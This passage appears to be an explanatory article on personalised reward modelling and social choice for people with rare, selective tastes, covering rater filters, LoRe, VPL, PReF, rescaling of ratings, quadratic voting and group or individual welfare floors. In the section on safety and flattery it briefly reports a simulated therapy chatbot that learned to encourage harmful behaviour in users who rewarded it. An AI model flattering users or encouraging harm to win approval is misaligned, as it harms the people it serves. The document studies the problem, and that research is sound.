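A selective person can fail these checks even if their taste is entirely conventional. Each session had 54 answers. Someone who gives a 5 to the group's favourite and a 2 to the other 53 has a correlation of only 0.23, because identical scores can't show any agreement about how the rest compare. Their single 5 also has a standardised score of 7.3, far above the limit of 2. A person who uses only two scores needs to give the higher one at least five times to reach a correlation of 0.5, even if those ratings go to the group's five favourites.

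There is still a good case for filters, because some outliers are careless. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who gave the same reply 91 on one occasion and 50 on another, when all the chatbot had done was repeat the user's message. In *QoNext*, some answers were deliberately inaccurate, and anyone who consistently ranked those above the accurate ones probably wasn't reading. Keeping careless raters also makes it harder to learn from everyone else.

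### Repeating the rare approvals

Repeated items can separate careless raters from people with distinctive taste. Suppose two people each have a correlation of 0.3 with the group, and both rate the same items again a week later. One person's two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.8, and the other's have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula from psychology estimates how well each person would agree with the group if their own ratings contained no noise:

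correlation without noise = correlation with the group / √(correlation with their own earlier ratings)

The result is 0.34 for the consistent person, whose taste does seem to differ from the group's. It is 0.95 for the other person, so that person may share the group's taste but rate carelessly. The calculation assumes that the group's average contains little noise, and it can't detect a consistent misunderstanding, such as thinking that 1 is the best score.

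For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that this adds about 5% to the cost.

Repeating randomly chosen items wouldn't reveal much about a selective person, though. If someone approves 1% of items, there is an 82% chance that 20 random repeats include none they approved. The rate of agreement between their first and second responses is misleading too, because a person who pressed the heart at random on 1% of items would respond the same way twice 98% of the time. The repeats should therefore include the few items the person approved, mixed with others they didn't.

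In the earlier example of stray approvals, Ana loved 1% of answers. She approved half of those and 0.5% of the rest, so there is about a 50% chance that she loves an answer she approved. If she sees that answer again and approves it again, the chance rises to about 99%. If she doesn't, it falls only to about 33%, because she often leaves loved answers unmarked. Asking her directly for a rating would resolve the uncertainty faster.

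The repeats should also be on different days, since a mood can last for a whole session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the effects of mood may not average out if many annotators work under the same stressful conditions. Suppose people choose terse answers 90% of the time when they are busy and 30% when they are relaxed. If they are busy half the time in ordinary life but 80% of the time while annotating, they will choose terse answers in 78% of the labels instead of 60%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't correct this. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no evidence that this has happened.

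A preference that depends on mood can still be real. If Ana loves terse answers only when she is busy, her approval on a busy day is sincere, but a system that gives her terse answers every day has learned the wrong preference.

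## Learning a separate reward for each person from few signals

Even if repeated approvals show that Ana really loves terse answers, a pooled reward model can't score answers differently for her. A *personalised reward model* can, because its scores depend on the person as well as the answer. It can rank R first for Ana and P first for everyone else, but it has to learn her ranking from very few signals.

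### Why a separate model for each person fails

The obvious approach is to train a separate reward model on each person's choices alone, which works when data are plentiful. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Separate models, some trained on 100,000 comparisons from one user, came second, and the best method improved on them by at most 6%.

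Few people will give a chatbot that many comparisons. A simple reward model might describe each answer with 4,096 numbers and learn a weight for each. If a person has made four choices, countless settings of those weights fit all four but predict different fifth choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate model for each person needed about 25 times as many answers per person as a method that shared information between people. Even Raj's lines, which have only a slope and an offset for each person, predicted better with shrinkage.

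Sharing helps because many people care about the same features of an answer, such as length, tone and detail, even if they want different things. A system can learn from everyone how to recognise a terse answer, and then it only has to learn from Ana how much she values terseness.

### LoRe's shared functions and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this idea, which also underlies matrix factorisation, to chatbot answers. LoRe stands for low-rank reward modelling and works in three steps:

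1. An existing reward model, which stays fixed, turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers.
2. Training uses everyone's choices to learn K shared reward functions, each of which turns those numbers into one score. At the same time, it learns K weights for each person.
3. When a new person arrives, the shared functions stay fixed and the system fits only that person's K weights to their few choices.

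A person's reward for an answer is then

r = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K

where R₁ to R_K are the answer's scores on the shared functions and w₁ to w_K are the person's weights. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The Bradley-Terry model turns differences in r into chances of choosing each answer, as usual.

Suppose there are two shared functions, one for friendliness and one for precision. A friendly answer scores 2 for friendliness and 0 for precision, and a precise answer scores 0 and 2. Someone with weights of 0.8 on friendliness and 0.2 on precision values the friendly answer at 1.6 and the precise one at 0.4, and chooses the friendly one 77% of the time. Ana, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, chooses the precise one 83% of the time. LoRe can therefore reverse the order of two answers for different people, which a slope and an offset can't do. Real shared functions don't have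 names. Bose and colleagues chose K by testing values from 2 to 50 on held-out data.

LoRe also averages the training loss within each person before summing across people, so someone who makes 50 choices has no more influence on the shared functions than someone who makes five. In a pooled log of hearts, people who give more hearts have more influence.

The rule against negative weights can be a problem for someone with unusual taste. If no shared function rewards bluntness, LoRe can give Ana a weight of zero on friendliness but can't represent that she dislikes it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to keep AI systems up to date as society's values change. It reuses LoRe but drops the rule, so the model can represent people who dislike what others like.

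### Other ways to describe a person

*Variational preference learning*, or VPL, replaces the weights with a hidden description of the person. In the version by Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, one neural network, the encoder, reads several of a person's choices and produces a probability distribution over a list of numbers, z. A second network takes an answer and z and outputs the reward. Training maximises

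(how well z predicts the person's choices) − (how far the distribution of z moves from a standard starting distribution)

The second term is a form of shrinkage, because the encoder's output moves away from the starting distribution only when this improves the predictions enough. For a new person, the encoder takes their choices as input and needs no further training.

PAL, another method from 2024, represents each person as an *ideal point* in a space of possible answers. The closer an answer is to that point, the more the person should like it. This seems well suited to narrow taste. If Ana likes answers of about 50 words, an ideal point can predict that she will dislike both 500-word and five-word answers, whereas a function that rewards brevity would favour the five-word answer. According to Bose and colleagues, one version of PAL builds each ideal point by mixing a few shared prototypes,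 so it places even a person whose tastes are more extreme than every prototype somewhere between them.

*In-context adaptation* uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to read some of a person's choices as examples and predict the next one, with no explicit description of the person. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simplified transformer can remain wrong about some new people however many choices it reads. The proof depends on their transformer's design, which averages the person's choices and applies one fixed linear rule to the result, so their conclusion that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient goes too far. Fitting a person's weights directly doesn't have this limit, provided that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the shared functions can express the person's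 taste.

To address this, they add response times, using the same psychological model as Echenique and colleagues. In data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, accuracy on new people after 16 choices was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without them. After four choices, it was 60.5% with them and 58.1% without. These people had already rated every food from −10 to 10, and the transformer received those ratings, so it had many more than 16 labels per person.

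### Accuracy on new people

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe, VPL and PAL on people whose choices were not used to train the shared model. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of two answers these people preferred.

| Data | Choices from each new person | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
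| Simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |

A gain of ten percentage points from about four choices is impressive, but LoRe gained only 2.4 points on the Reddit summaries, where annotators mostly agree.

The ranking of the other methods is less certain. Bose and colleagues ran VPL and PAL with the methods' original settings instead of tuning them for the new data, and on PRISM both did worse than a model that ignored who was choosing. Shenfeld and colleagues tuned every method equally on simulated users. VPL scored 80% after ten answers, close to their own method's 83%, while PAL scored 59%. They call these figures win rates in one place and a measure of prediction accuracy in another, so the results can't be compared directly with the table.

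Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a method finds what a selective person loves. Only about 2% of Ana's comparisons include an answer she loves, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only about two points of accuracy.

### Why rare tastes disappear first

With only K shared functions, a system can't represent every way in which people differ. It tends to keep the differences that explain most of the variation in people's choices. If a share q of people have a trait and the rest don't, the variance of the trait is

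q(1 − q)

The variance of a trait is 0.25 if half of people have it, and 0.0099 if 1 person in 100 does. A trait's contribution to the variation in choices is this variance multiplied by the square of its effect on choices, so a rare trait needs a much stronger effect to contribute as much as a common one.

| Share of people with the trait | Variance | Effect needed to match a trait held by half |
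|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 time as strong |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.7 times as strong |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 5 times as strong |

Very strong feelings about a rare trait often can't make up for its rarity, because a choice doesn't record how strong they are. If a common trait changes the chance of choosing an answer by 30 percentage points, the rare one would have to change it by about 150 points, which is impossible.

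Selectiveness makes this worse. Suppose the common trait matters in half of all pairs, while the rare trait matters only in the 2% of pairs that contain an answer people with that trait love. Even if both traits have the same effect where they matter, the common trait explains more than 600 times as much variation (0.25 × 0.5 against 0.0099 × 0.02).

The method of Shenfeld and colleagues most directly favors patterns that help predict many people's choices. It starts training with singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns that explain the most variation in a table of those choices. LoRe instead looks for functions that make the choices most probable, but it also benefits most from functions that improve predictions for many people.

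There may also be too little data to learn the rare function. In the PRISM test, Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on 643 people who had made about four choices each. If 1 person in 100 shared a taste, about six of those people would have it, and they would have made about 25 choices in total. LoRe has to learn 4,096 numbers for a single shared function. A service with a million users would have 10,000 people with the taste, which might be enough. But the taste's variance would still be 0.0099, so the system would also need a larger K to capture it.

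Developers who choose K by average accuracy could easily set it too low. Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six functions on PRISM, with choices simulated by language models and 40 answers from each new person. Suppose one more function raised accuracy from 60% to 80% for 1 person in 100 and changed nothing for the others. The average would rise by only 0.2 points, much less than the roughly one-point variation between repeated runs of LoRe on PRISM.

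In one of Dong and colleagues' datasets, one of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to capture that user's preferences, the separate model preserved them, and the shared model with the best average accuracy preserved them only partly. That shared model was also trained to predict the choices of a generic user, which may have pulled it towards the majority. It would probably preserve even less of a taste held by only one person in 100.

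### Tastes that no shared function can express

Suppose that Ana's favourite answers have a dry sense of humour, and that the shared functions measure only friendliness and precision. If a funny answer and a dull one score the same on both, the difference between their rewards is

w₁ × 0 + w₂ × 0 = 0

whatever her weights are. The system gives each answer a 50% chance of being her choice, and a thousand more choices from her won't change that.

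The fitted weights may also be misleading. If the funny answers she saw happened to be more precise than the others, the fit will raise her weight on precision. She then gets more precise answers, which may not be any funnier.

One warning sign is that predictions of a person's held-out choices stay poor even as the person provides more labels. A developer could then learn an extra function for that person, but this brings back the problem of training on one person's sparse data. Finding other people who make the same poorly predicted choices would help, if there are any.

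### Asking instead of waiting

A selective person's spontaneous approvals accumulate slowly. If Ana approves 1% of answers, a system has to show her about 1,500 to collect 15 approvals. It could instead ask her to compare 15 pairs of answers. Each comparison can provide up to 1 bit of information, whereas each answer in her approval log provides about 0.08 bits. Fifteen well-chosen comparisons could therefore provide as much information as nearly 190 logged answers.

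*Active elicitation* means choosing each question in light of the person's earlier answers. Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF. Like LoRe, it describes each person by weights on shared functions, but it also chooses which pair of answers to show next. If each question varies only one shared function, the remaining uncertainty about the person's weight on that function is roughly proportional to

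1 / (β + Σ p(1 − p)d²)

The sum runs over the questions already asked about that function. Here d is the difference between the two answers' scores, p is the predicted chance of choosing one of them, and β is a constant that pulls the weight towards zero when there is little data. Suppose β is 1 and Ana has answered ten questions about friendliness, each with d = 1 and p = 0.5, and none about precision. The uncertainty is 1/3.5, or 0.29, for friendliness and still 1 for precision, so PReF would ask about precision next and have a language model write two answers that differ mainly in precision.

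This search looks for the most informative question, not for an answer Ana will love, but good weights make the answers she loves easier to find. If the top tenth of answers by predicted reward contains half of those she loves, showing her only that tenth raises the share she loves from 1% to 5%. The questions can't reveal her taste for dry humour, though, because PReF measures uncertainty only within the shared functions.

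In simulations, PReF needed 15 answers to reach an accuracy that took more than 40 when the questions were chosen at random. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested it with 28 volunteers, who each compared 15 pairs to set their weights and then 15 more as a test. In the test, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's ordinary answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This result is more encouraging because the shared functions came entirely from simulated users. The study didn't examine selective people separately.

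People can also describe what they want in writing, as PRISM's participants did. Answers based on those descriptions beat ordinary ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Language models judged these comparisons, so PReF's advantage over written descriptions still needs testing with people.

Personalisation may narrow what people see. Dong and colleagues list filter bubbles and political polarisation among its risks, although they didn't measure either. Active elicitation works against this while it lasts, because its questions cover tastes on which there is little evidence. Once the questions stop, a system that shows only the answers with the highest predicted reward can fall into the same loop as the recommender that stopped showing silent films. Continuing to ask occasional questions would reduce this risk.

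Privacy is another concern, since a person's weights are a compact profile of their taste. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main patterns in their shared functions, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". Functions learned from political conversations could be just as easy to interpret and much more sensitive. People with rare tastes may be especially easy to identify from their weights. But a system could delete a person's choices after fitting the weights, and a few weights reveal less than a full history of conversations.

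### Effects on safety and flattery

Training a reward model on one person's preferences can damage what it has learned about safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for both and trained it further on individual users' preferences. Its performance on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench fell by up to 20% after training on two datasets of simulated users with more conflicting preferences. Performance stayed largely stable after training on the Reddit summaries, where people mostly agree and personalisation has little to change.

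Dong and colleagues retrained the model itself for each user. LoRe changes only a new person's weights and leaves the shared functions alone, so one person's choices can't erase what those functions have learned. The person could still get a low weight on a function that penalises dangerous answers. A developer could prevent this by adding a safety score with the same fixed weight for everyone, but Dong and colleagues tested neither LoRe nor this safeguard.

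Flattery is harder to handle this way, because it often pleases the person receiving it. The simulated therapy chatbot described earlier learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the users who rewarded it for doing so, and a personalised reward model would make such users easier to identify. For other users, personalisation could reduce flattery. If Ana's rare approvals go to blunt answers, a model fitted to her should flatter her less than a pooled model trained on people who enjoy flattery. None of these studies measured flattery, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

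### How hard it is to predict one person's preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 2,830 questions, each from a different person and with a list of what that person wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. On the personal criteria, human annotators scored the answers that followed the list at 4.84 to 4.93 out of 5, depending on the subject, and the others at 1.44 to 1.49.

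The most accurate reward model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 75.9% of the time in its best subject, lifestyle and personal development, and 72.4% in its worst, arts and entertainment. The models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the person. They could still beat chance because what one person wants overlaps with what most people want, and because the rejected answers were somewhat worse in general, with helpfulness scores of 4.30 to 4.55 compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred answers. The 75.9% therefore reflects general judgement, and a model that had information about the person might do better.

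Most of the reward models became less accurate when they were given the person's earlier questions. Ma and colleagues think this happened because the models were never trained on such histories. They then trained a separate model to turn each history into a list of what the person probably wanted from the new answer. With that list, the reward models regained their original accuracy and often exceeded it. With the true list, they were nearly perfect. Current models can therefore judge an answer against a person's wishes, but have trouble inferring those wishes.

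Versions of VPL scored 58% to 67% on the benchmark, and versions of PAL scored 49% to 51%. Both methods rely on several choices from the same person, but the benchmark has only one question from each person, so it isn't a fair test of either. For the same reason, it can't show whether a method finds the few things a selective person loves.

Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores also lead to better chatbot answers by using six reward models to train a small language model. The rank correlation between benchmark score and answer quality was 0.37, higher than for two earlier benchmarks (0.03 and 0.14) but still weak, and six models are too few to estimate it precisely.

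Predicting individuals well is only part of pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that it doesn't show that a system represents disagreement across a population. If one answer has to serve several people, a developer also can't simply add up their personal rewards, because rewards learned from choices can have very different scales for different people, as Poddar and colleagues warn.

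## How much a selective person's preferences should count

Some outputs have to be the same for everyone, such as a chatbot's default style or a rule for allocating donated kidneys. A developer who knows exactly how much Ana prefers R to P must still decide how much weight to give her preference relative to those of the other nine people. That decision depends on what is fair, so better measurement doesn't settle it.

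### Four rules for one set of ratings

The table shows the results of applying four rules to Ana's example, assuming for now that each rating means the same for everyone. It omits Q and S because they never win.

| Rule | Result for P | Result for R | Winner | People like Ana, out of ten, needed for R to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average rating | 4.7 | 4.1 | P | 3 |
| Highest product of all ten ratings | 3,906,250 | 1,310,720 | P | 2 |
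| Highest rating from the least satisfied person | 2 | 4 | R | 1 |
| A separate answer for each person | 5 from each of the nine | 5 from Ana | Both | – |

A classic argument for the average comes from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) rely on it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If a society chooses rationally under risk, and is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its choices must follow a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so giving Ana the same weight as everyone else is a further moral judgement.

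The mathematician John Nash proposed the product in 1950 as a fair solution to bargaining problems. It gives more weight to raising low ratings than the average does. Raising one rating from 2 to 4 doubles the product, while raising one from 4 to 5 increases the product by only a quarter. In Ana's example, replacing P with R multiplies her rating by 2.5 but each of the other nine by 0.8, so the product falls by two-thirds.

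*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defends the third rule on egalitarian grounds, arguing that a shared model shouldn't sacrifice a minority to please the majority. Under this rule, R wins because nobody rates it below 4. However, the rule can be very sensitive to one person. If an eleventh person gave every answer a 1, all four would tie.

Giving different users different answers avoids the conflict between their preferences. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user. Each type values its favourite answer at 1 and the other type's favourite at 0. Giving everyone the same answer, or a random mix of the two, produces an average value of 0.5, while giving each type its favourite produces an average of 1.

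The other three rules depend on how Ana's numbers compare with other people's. Stretching her scale can change which answer has the highest average, but not which has the highest product. Moving the zero point can change the highest product too. If a rating of 2 counts as zero, P's product is zero and R wins. Either change can affect which answer the worst-off rule picks. If Ana is merely strict, and a 2 from her is as good as a 4 from the others, the least satisfied person is equally well off with P and R.

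### Whether a rare 5 means more welfare

A rare 5 may reflect more enjoyment than a common one, depending on why it is rare. Suppose two people's enjoyment of answers follows the same bell curve, but a strict person gives a 5 only to the top 1% and a lenient person gives it to the top half. On average, the strict person's 5s go to answers they enjoy 2.7 standard deviations more than usual, compared with 0.8 for the lenient person. But if someone's 5s are rare because of narrow taste, each may reflect the same enjoyment as anyone else's. And if they are rare because the person seldom clicks, we can't infer anything about enjoyment from their rarity.

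Even the first case assumes that both people's enjoyment varies by the same amount, which their ratings can't establish. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) explains that economists use utility to represent a person's preferences, and that its unit is arbitrary. Preferences alone therefore can't show whether the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to Alice as the difference between beer and vodka matters to Bob.

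They distinguish three reasons for putting people on a common scale anyway. One is to claim that the rescaled numbers are accurate, for example that everyone's best outcome is equally good for them. Another is to be fair even if people's feelings differ in strength, so that a "utility monster" with extremely strong preferences doesn't control every decision. The third is to reach an agreement when there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger. A developer can therefore rescale Ana's ratings without claiming to know how much she enjoys R.

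### Equal range, equal variance and equal budgets

*Equal range* sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that this is the only way to compare people if utility just measures the strength of their preferences. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other systems are just as symmetrical, such as the equal budget described earlier, which sets everyone's worst option to 0 and makes each person's utilities add up to 1.

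Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare such methods by whether they give everyone "equal say". Most of their article is about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they regard comparing people as mathematically the same problem. They acknowledge the possible objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If that is right, equal say is easier to defend for people than for theories.

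They reject equal range because it ignores everything between the best and worst options. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. Equal range makes a lie as bad under the ban as those ten billion lives are under utilitarianism. So she mustn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her confidence in the ban falls to 0.000001%.

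Scaling every rater's scores to the same range, from 0 to 1, favours people who often use both ends of it. If one person loves half of all answers, another loves 1%, and both are indifferent among the rest, the standard deviation of their scores is 0.5 for the first person and about 0.1 for the second. The first person therefore has about five times as much influence over answers in general.

Equal budgets have the opposite bias. A person who loves 1% of answers is the mirror image of one who loves 99% and dislikes the rest, so it is hard to see why either should have more say. Yet with an equal budget, the gap between a loved and an unloved answer is 99 times larger for the person who loves 1%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's method for this reason.

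They favour *equal variance*, which is the same as standardising, and give two arguments for it. The first is geometric. Each person's scores form a point with one coordinate for each answer. The point for someone indifferent among all answers lies on the line where every coordinate is equal. The further a person's point is from that line, the more the person can affect a decision. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's scores, so equal variance puts everyone's point at the same distance from the line.

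The second argument is about voting power, defined here by both how often a small increase in someone's weight would change the decision and how much better the new decision would be for that person. Equal variance is the only method that gives everyone equal voting power in this sense.

The geometric argument depends on how one measures distance, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously right. Measuring by the largest difference leads to equal range, while adding up the differences leads to equalising people's average distance from their own median. The choice matters greatly for a selective person, because equal range weights rare approvals as centring does, while the median method weights them as an equal budget does.

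In Ana's example, P still wins with equal range or equal budgets, as it did after standardising. To win, R would need four people like Ana out of ten with equal range, and three with equal budgets.

A developer must also choose which answers to include when rescaling. Suppose Ana rates four answers 2, 2, 2 and 3. Rescaling within that set makes her mild preference for the last one count as much as her love of R. Rescaling across everything she might see keeps that preference small. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the wider version because it lets some decisions matter more to a person than others. They also show that rescaling within each decision can produce a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. But the wider version needs a long record of ratings, which selective people who seldom rate anything don't provide.

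### The incentive to exaggerate

If a system gives strong feelings more weight, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose all ten people gave their favourite answer a 5 and everything else a 1. P's average lead over R would grow from 0.6 to 3.2. Ana has little room to exaggerate because she already uses most of the scale to separate R from P, but the other nine have plenty. The worst-off rule is even easier to manipulate, since any one of the nine could make R lose to P by giving R a 1.

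*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post on joint work with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, adds that rescaling can't solve this. Unless one person decides everything, people can sometimes gain by lying under any method that never picks an outcome when another would be better for everybody.

LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI, lets users who feel strongly cast a strong vote by holding down the vote button. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth 1 or 2 points and a strong vote is worth 1 to 16, depending on how many points the user has earned from others. Strong votes don't use up these points. When the site's developers introduced strong votes, they hoped that good faith and the small inconvenience of holding the button would prevent overuse.

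That arrangement can penalise restraint. At 1,000 earned points, an ordinary vote is worth 2 and a strong one 6. Suppose two users at that level each upvote 100 comments. One uses strong votes every time and gives 600 points, while the other saves them for the five best comments and gives 220. The selective user's votes contain more information about which comments stand out, but the other user has almost three times as much influence. A strong vote's weight also depends on the user's points, so a newcomer with none gives 1 point with either kind of vote, however much they love a comment.

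*Quadratic voting* charges for intensity instead. In the version by Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Quadratic Voting*, people buy votes on a yes-or-no decision and pay the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The money goes back to the participants. At v votes, buying slightly more costs about 2v per vote. A person should therefore keep buying until

2v = value of changing the outcome × chance that one more vote changes it

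If that chance is the same for everyone, the number of votes each person buys is proportional to how much they care. In the earlier case, where nine people each preferred P by 0.5 and Ana preferred R by 10, the nine would together buy 4.5 votes for every 10 that Ana buys. R would win, as it should if the aim is to maximise average utility. Lalley and Weyl prove that, under standard conditions, this method is fully efficient in large populations. *Voting Squared* (2015) presents it as a cure for the tyranny of the majority, arguing that older remedies such as supermajority rules and judicially protected rights cause gridlock or corruption.

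Paying for votes with money favours the rich. In a later paper, also called *Quadratic voting*, Lalley and Weyl have people pay with "voice credits" instead. If everyone had the same number of credits to spend on the answers they see, someone who approves 1% of answers could give each approved answer about seven times as many votes as someone who approves half (√50 ≈ 7.1). This ratio lies between those for equal variance and an equal budget. But a chatbot that charged credits for hearts would probably receive even fewer hearts, and few users would work out how best to spend their credits.

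Another option is to ignore the intensity of preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues study *random dictatorship*, which in effect picks a person at random for each decision and follows their preference. Exaggerating a preference can't help, because only its direction matters. Between P and R, Ana would decide one time in ten. Her average rating would rise from 2 to 2.3, and each other person's would fall from 5 to 4.9. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a small group cares intensely and the majority mildly disagrees. The losses were limited in the four sets of human choices they analysed, which didn't have that pattern.

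An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that when a system learns its own voting rule, training can underestimate how much people gain from lying, because it may fail to find the lies that would benefit them most.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims that work on pluralistic alignment often starts from. *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. *Steerable pluralism* means following a perspective someone has specified. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

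Suppose, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example, that people disagree about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would explain the main positions. A steerable chatbot, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, would reason from that priority. A distributional chatbot would recommend a broad expansion half the time if half the population wanted one.

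Overton pluralism could help a selective person by including an answer that a single-answer system would leave out. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise them. But including more perspectives makes answers longer, which doesn't suit someone who loves terse ones. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance if developers define the range of reasonable answers badly.

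Distributional pluralism would give everyone R about 10% of the time, so Ana would usually get P. Matching the population doesn't ensure that each answer reaches the people who want it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall rate of 50%.

Steerable pluralism offers the most to someone who belongs to no recognised group, provided they can describe what they love. Someone who only recognises it on sight can't give the model that description. In the research that Wu and Bodhwani classified, the preferences that defined success were always those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation for individuals as a related but separate subject.

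### Protection for groups

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, applies the worst-off rule to groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model, at each step, to increase the reward for whichever group has the lowest.

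The MaxMin-RLHF experiments used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users. When the groups were equal in size, an ordinary reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42%. In another test, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat those of the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. An ordinary reward model trained on equal groups, the fairest comparison, scored 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 prompts, so some of the difference could be chance.

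A lone selective person may gain nothing. In a population of ten, the method might give Ana her own group. With a million users and two reward models, it would assign her to the group whose choices were closer to hers and protect that group's average, even though she could still be the least satisfied person in it.

Brodkey and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so someone can be a programmer, a Spanish speaker and a person who asks for short answers. Their method, GLHF, chooses answers based on a user's combination of groups. For every group, it tries to ensure that no single answer, or fixed mix of answers, would be much more popular with the group's members than what they receive. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group's distortion was 1.08 on average, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the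 group received about 93% of what the best single mix would have given it, compared with 78% under Nash learning.

The developer must name the groups in advance, and small groups get weaker guarantees. With four answers and 100 groups, the proven bound is too loose to be useful for a group until about 3,900 of its members have each given a comparison, although the method may work well with fewer. A person outside the named groups is covered only by the guarantee for the average of all users, which the method could meet while giving Ana P every time.

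A developer could make selective raters a named group, but this would help only if they loved the same things. If one loved terse answers and another loved long stories, GLHF would treat them identically unless they also belonged to different groups.

### Protection for individuals

Freedman's method, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, fits a personal reward model to each of many people, without requiring recognised groups. It uses a sample of these models as a jury. Each simulated juror ranks several possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman tested juries of 30 with invented moral values meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With mixed juries, they agreed on only one of three questions.

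Ana would have her own vote only if the jury included her, and even then the other jurors could outvote her. If 1 person in 100 shares her taste, 74% of random juries of 30 would contain nobody with that taste. Because the ballots are rankings, multiplying all of a juror's scores by 1,000 doesn't change the ballot, and a juror who adores R has no more influence than one who barely prefers it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum level. In Ana's example, giving everyone R a third of the time and P otherwise would meet a minimum of 3. Ana's average rating would rise from 2 to 3, and the average across all ten people would fall from 4.7 to 4.5. The minimum has the same effect as counting Ana as three people, the weight at which P and R tie.

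In a test on 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers, maximising total welfare without floors left some people worse off than a model that chose at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people. A selective person could benefit from a floor without belonging to any group, but the system needs a good estimate of that person's preferences to know when they have fallen below it.

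Collecting better estimates raises the question of fairness again, because human feedback is expensive. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) start with an AI system that predicts each person's choices. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), then decides which predictions to replace with the person's real answers. Each person's utility, U, is 1 minus the average squared error in their labels. WAPA chooses the answers to collect so as to maximise

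Σ w × h(U + ε), where h(u) = u^ρ / ρ, or log u if ρ = 0

The sum runs over people, w is a person's weight, and ε is a small constant. When ε is zero and the weights are equal, ρ = 1 gives the average and ρ = 0 gives the product. As ρ becomes very negative, the formula approaches the worst-off rule. If Ana's ratings replace U, P still wins at ρ = −1, but R wins at ρ = −2.

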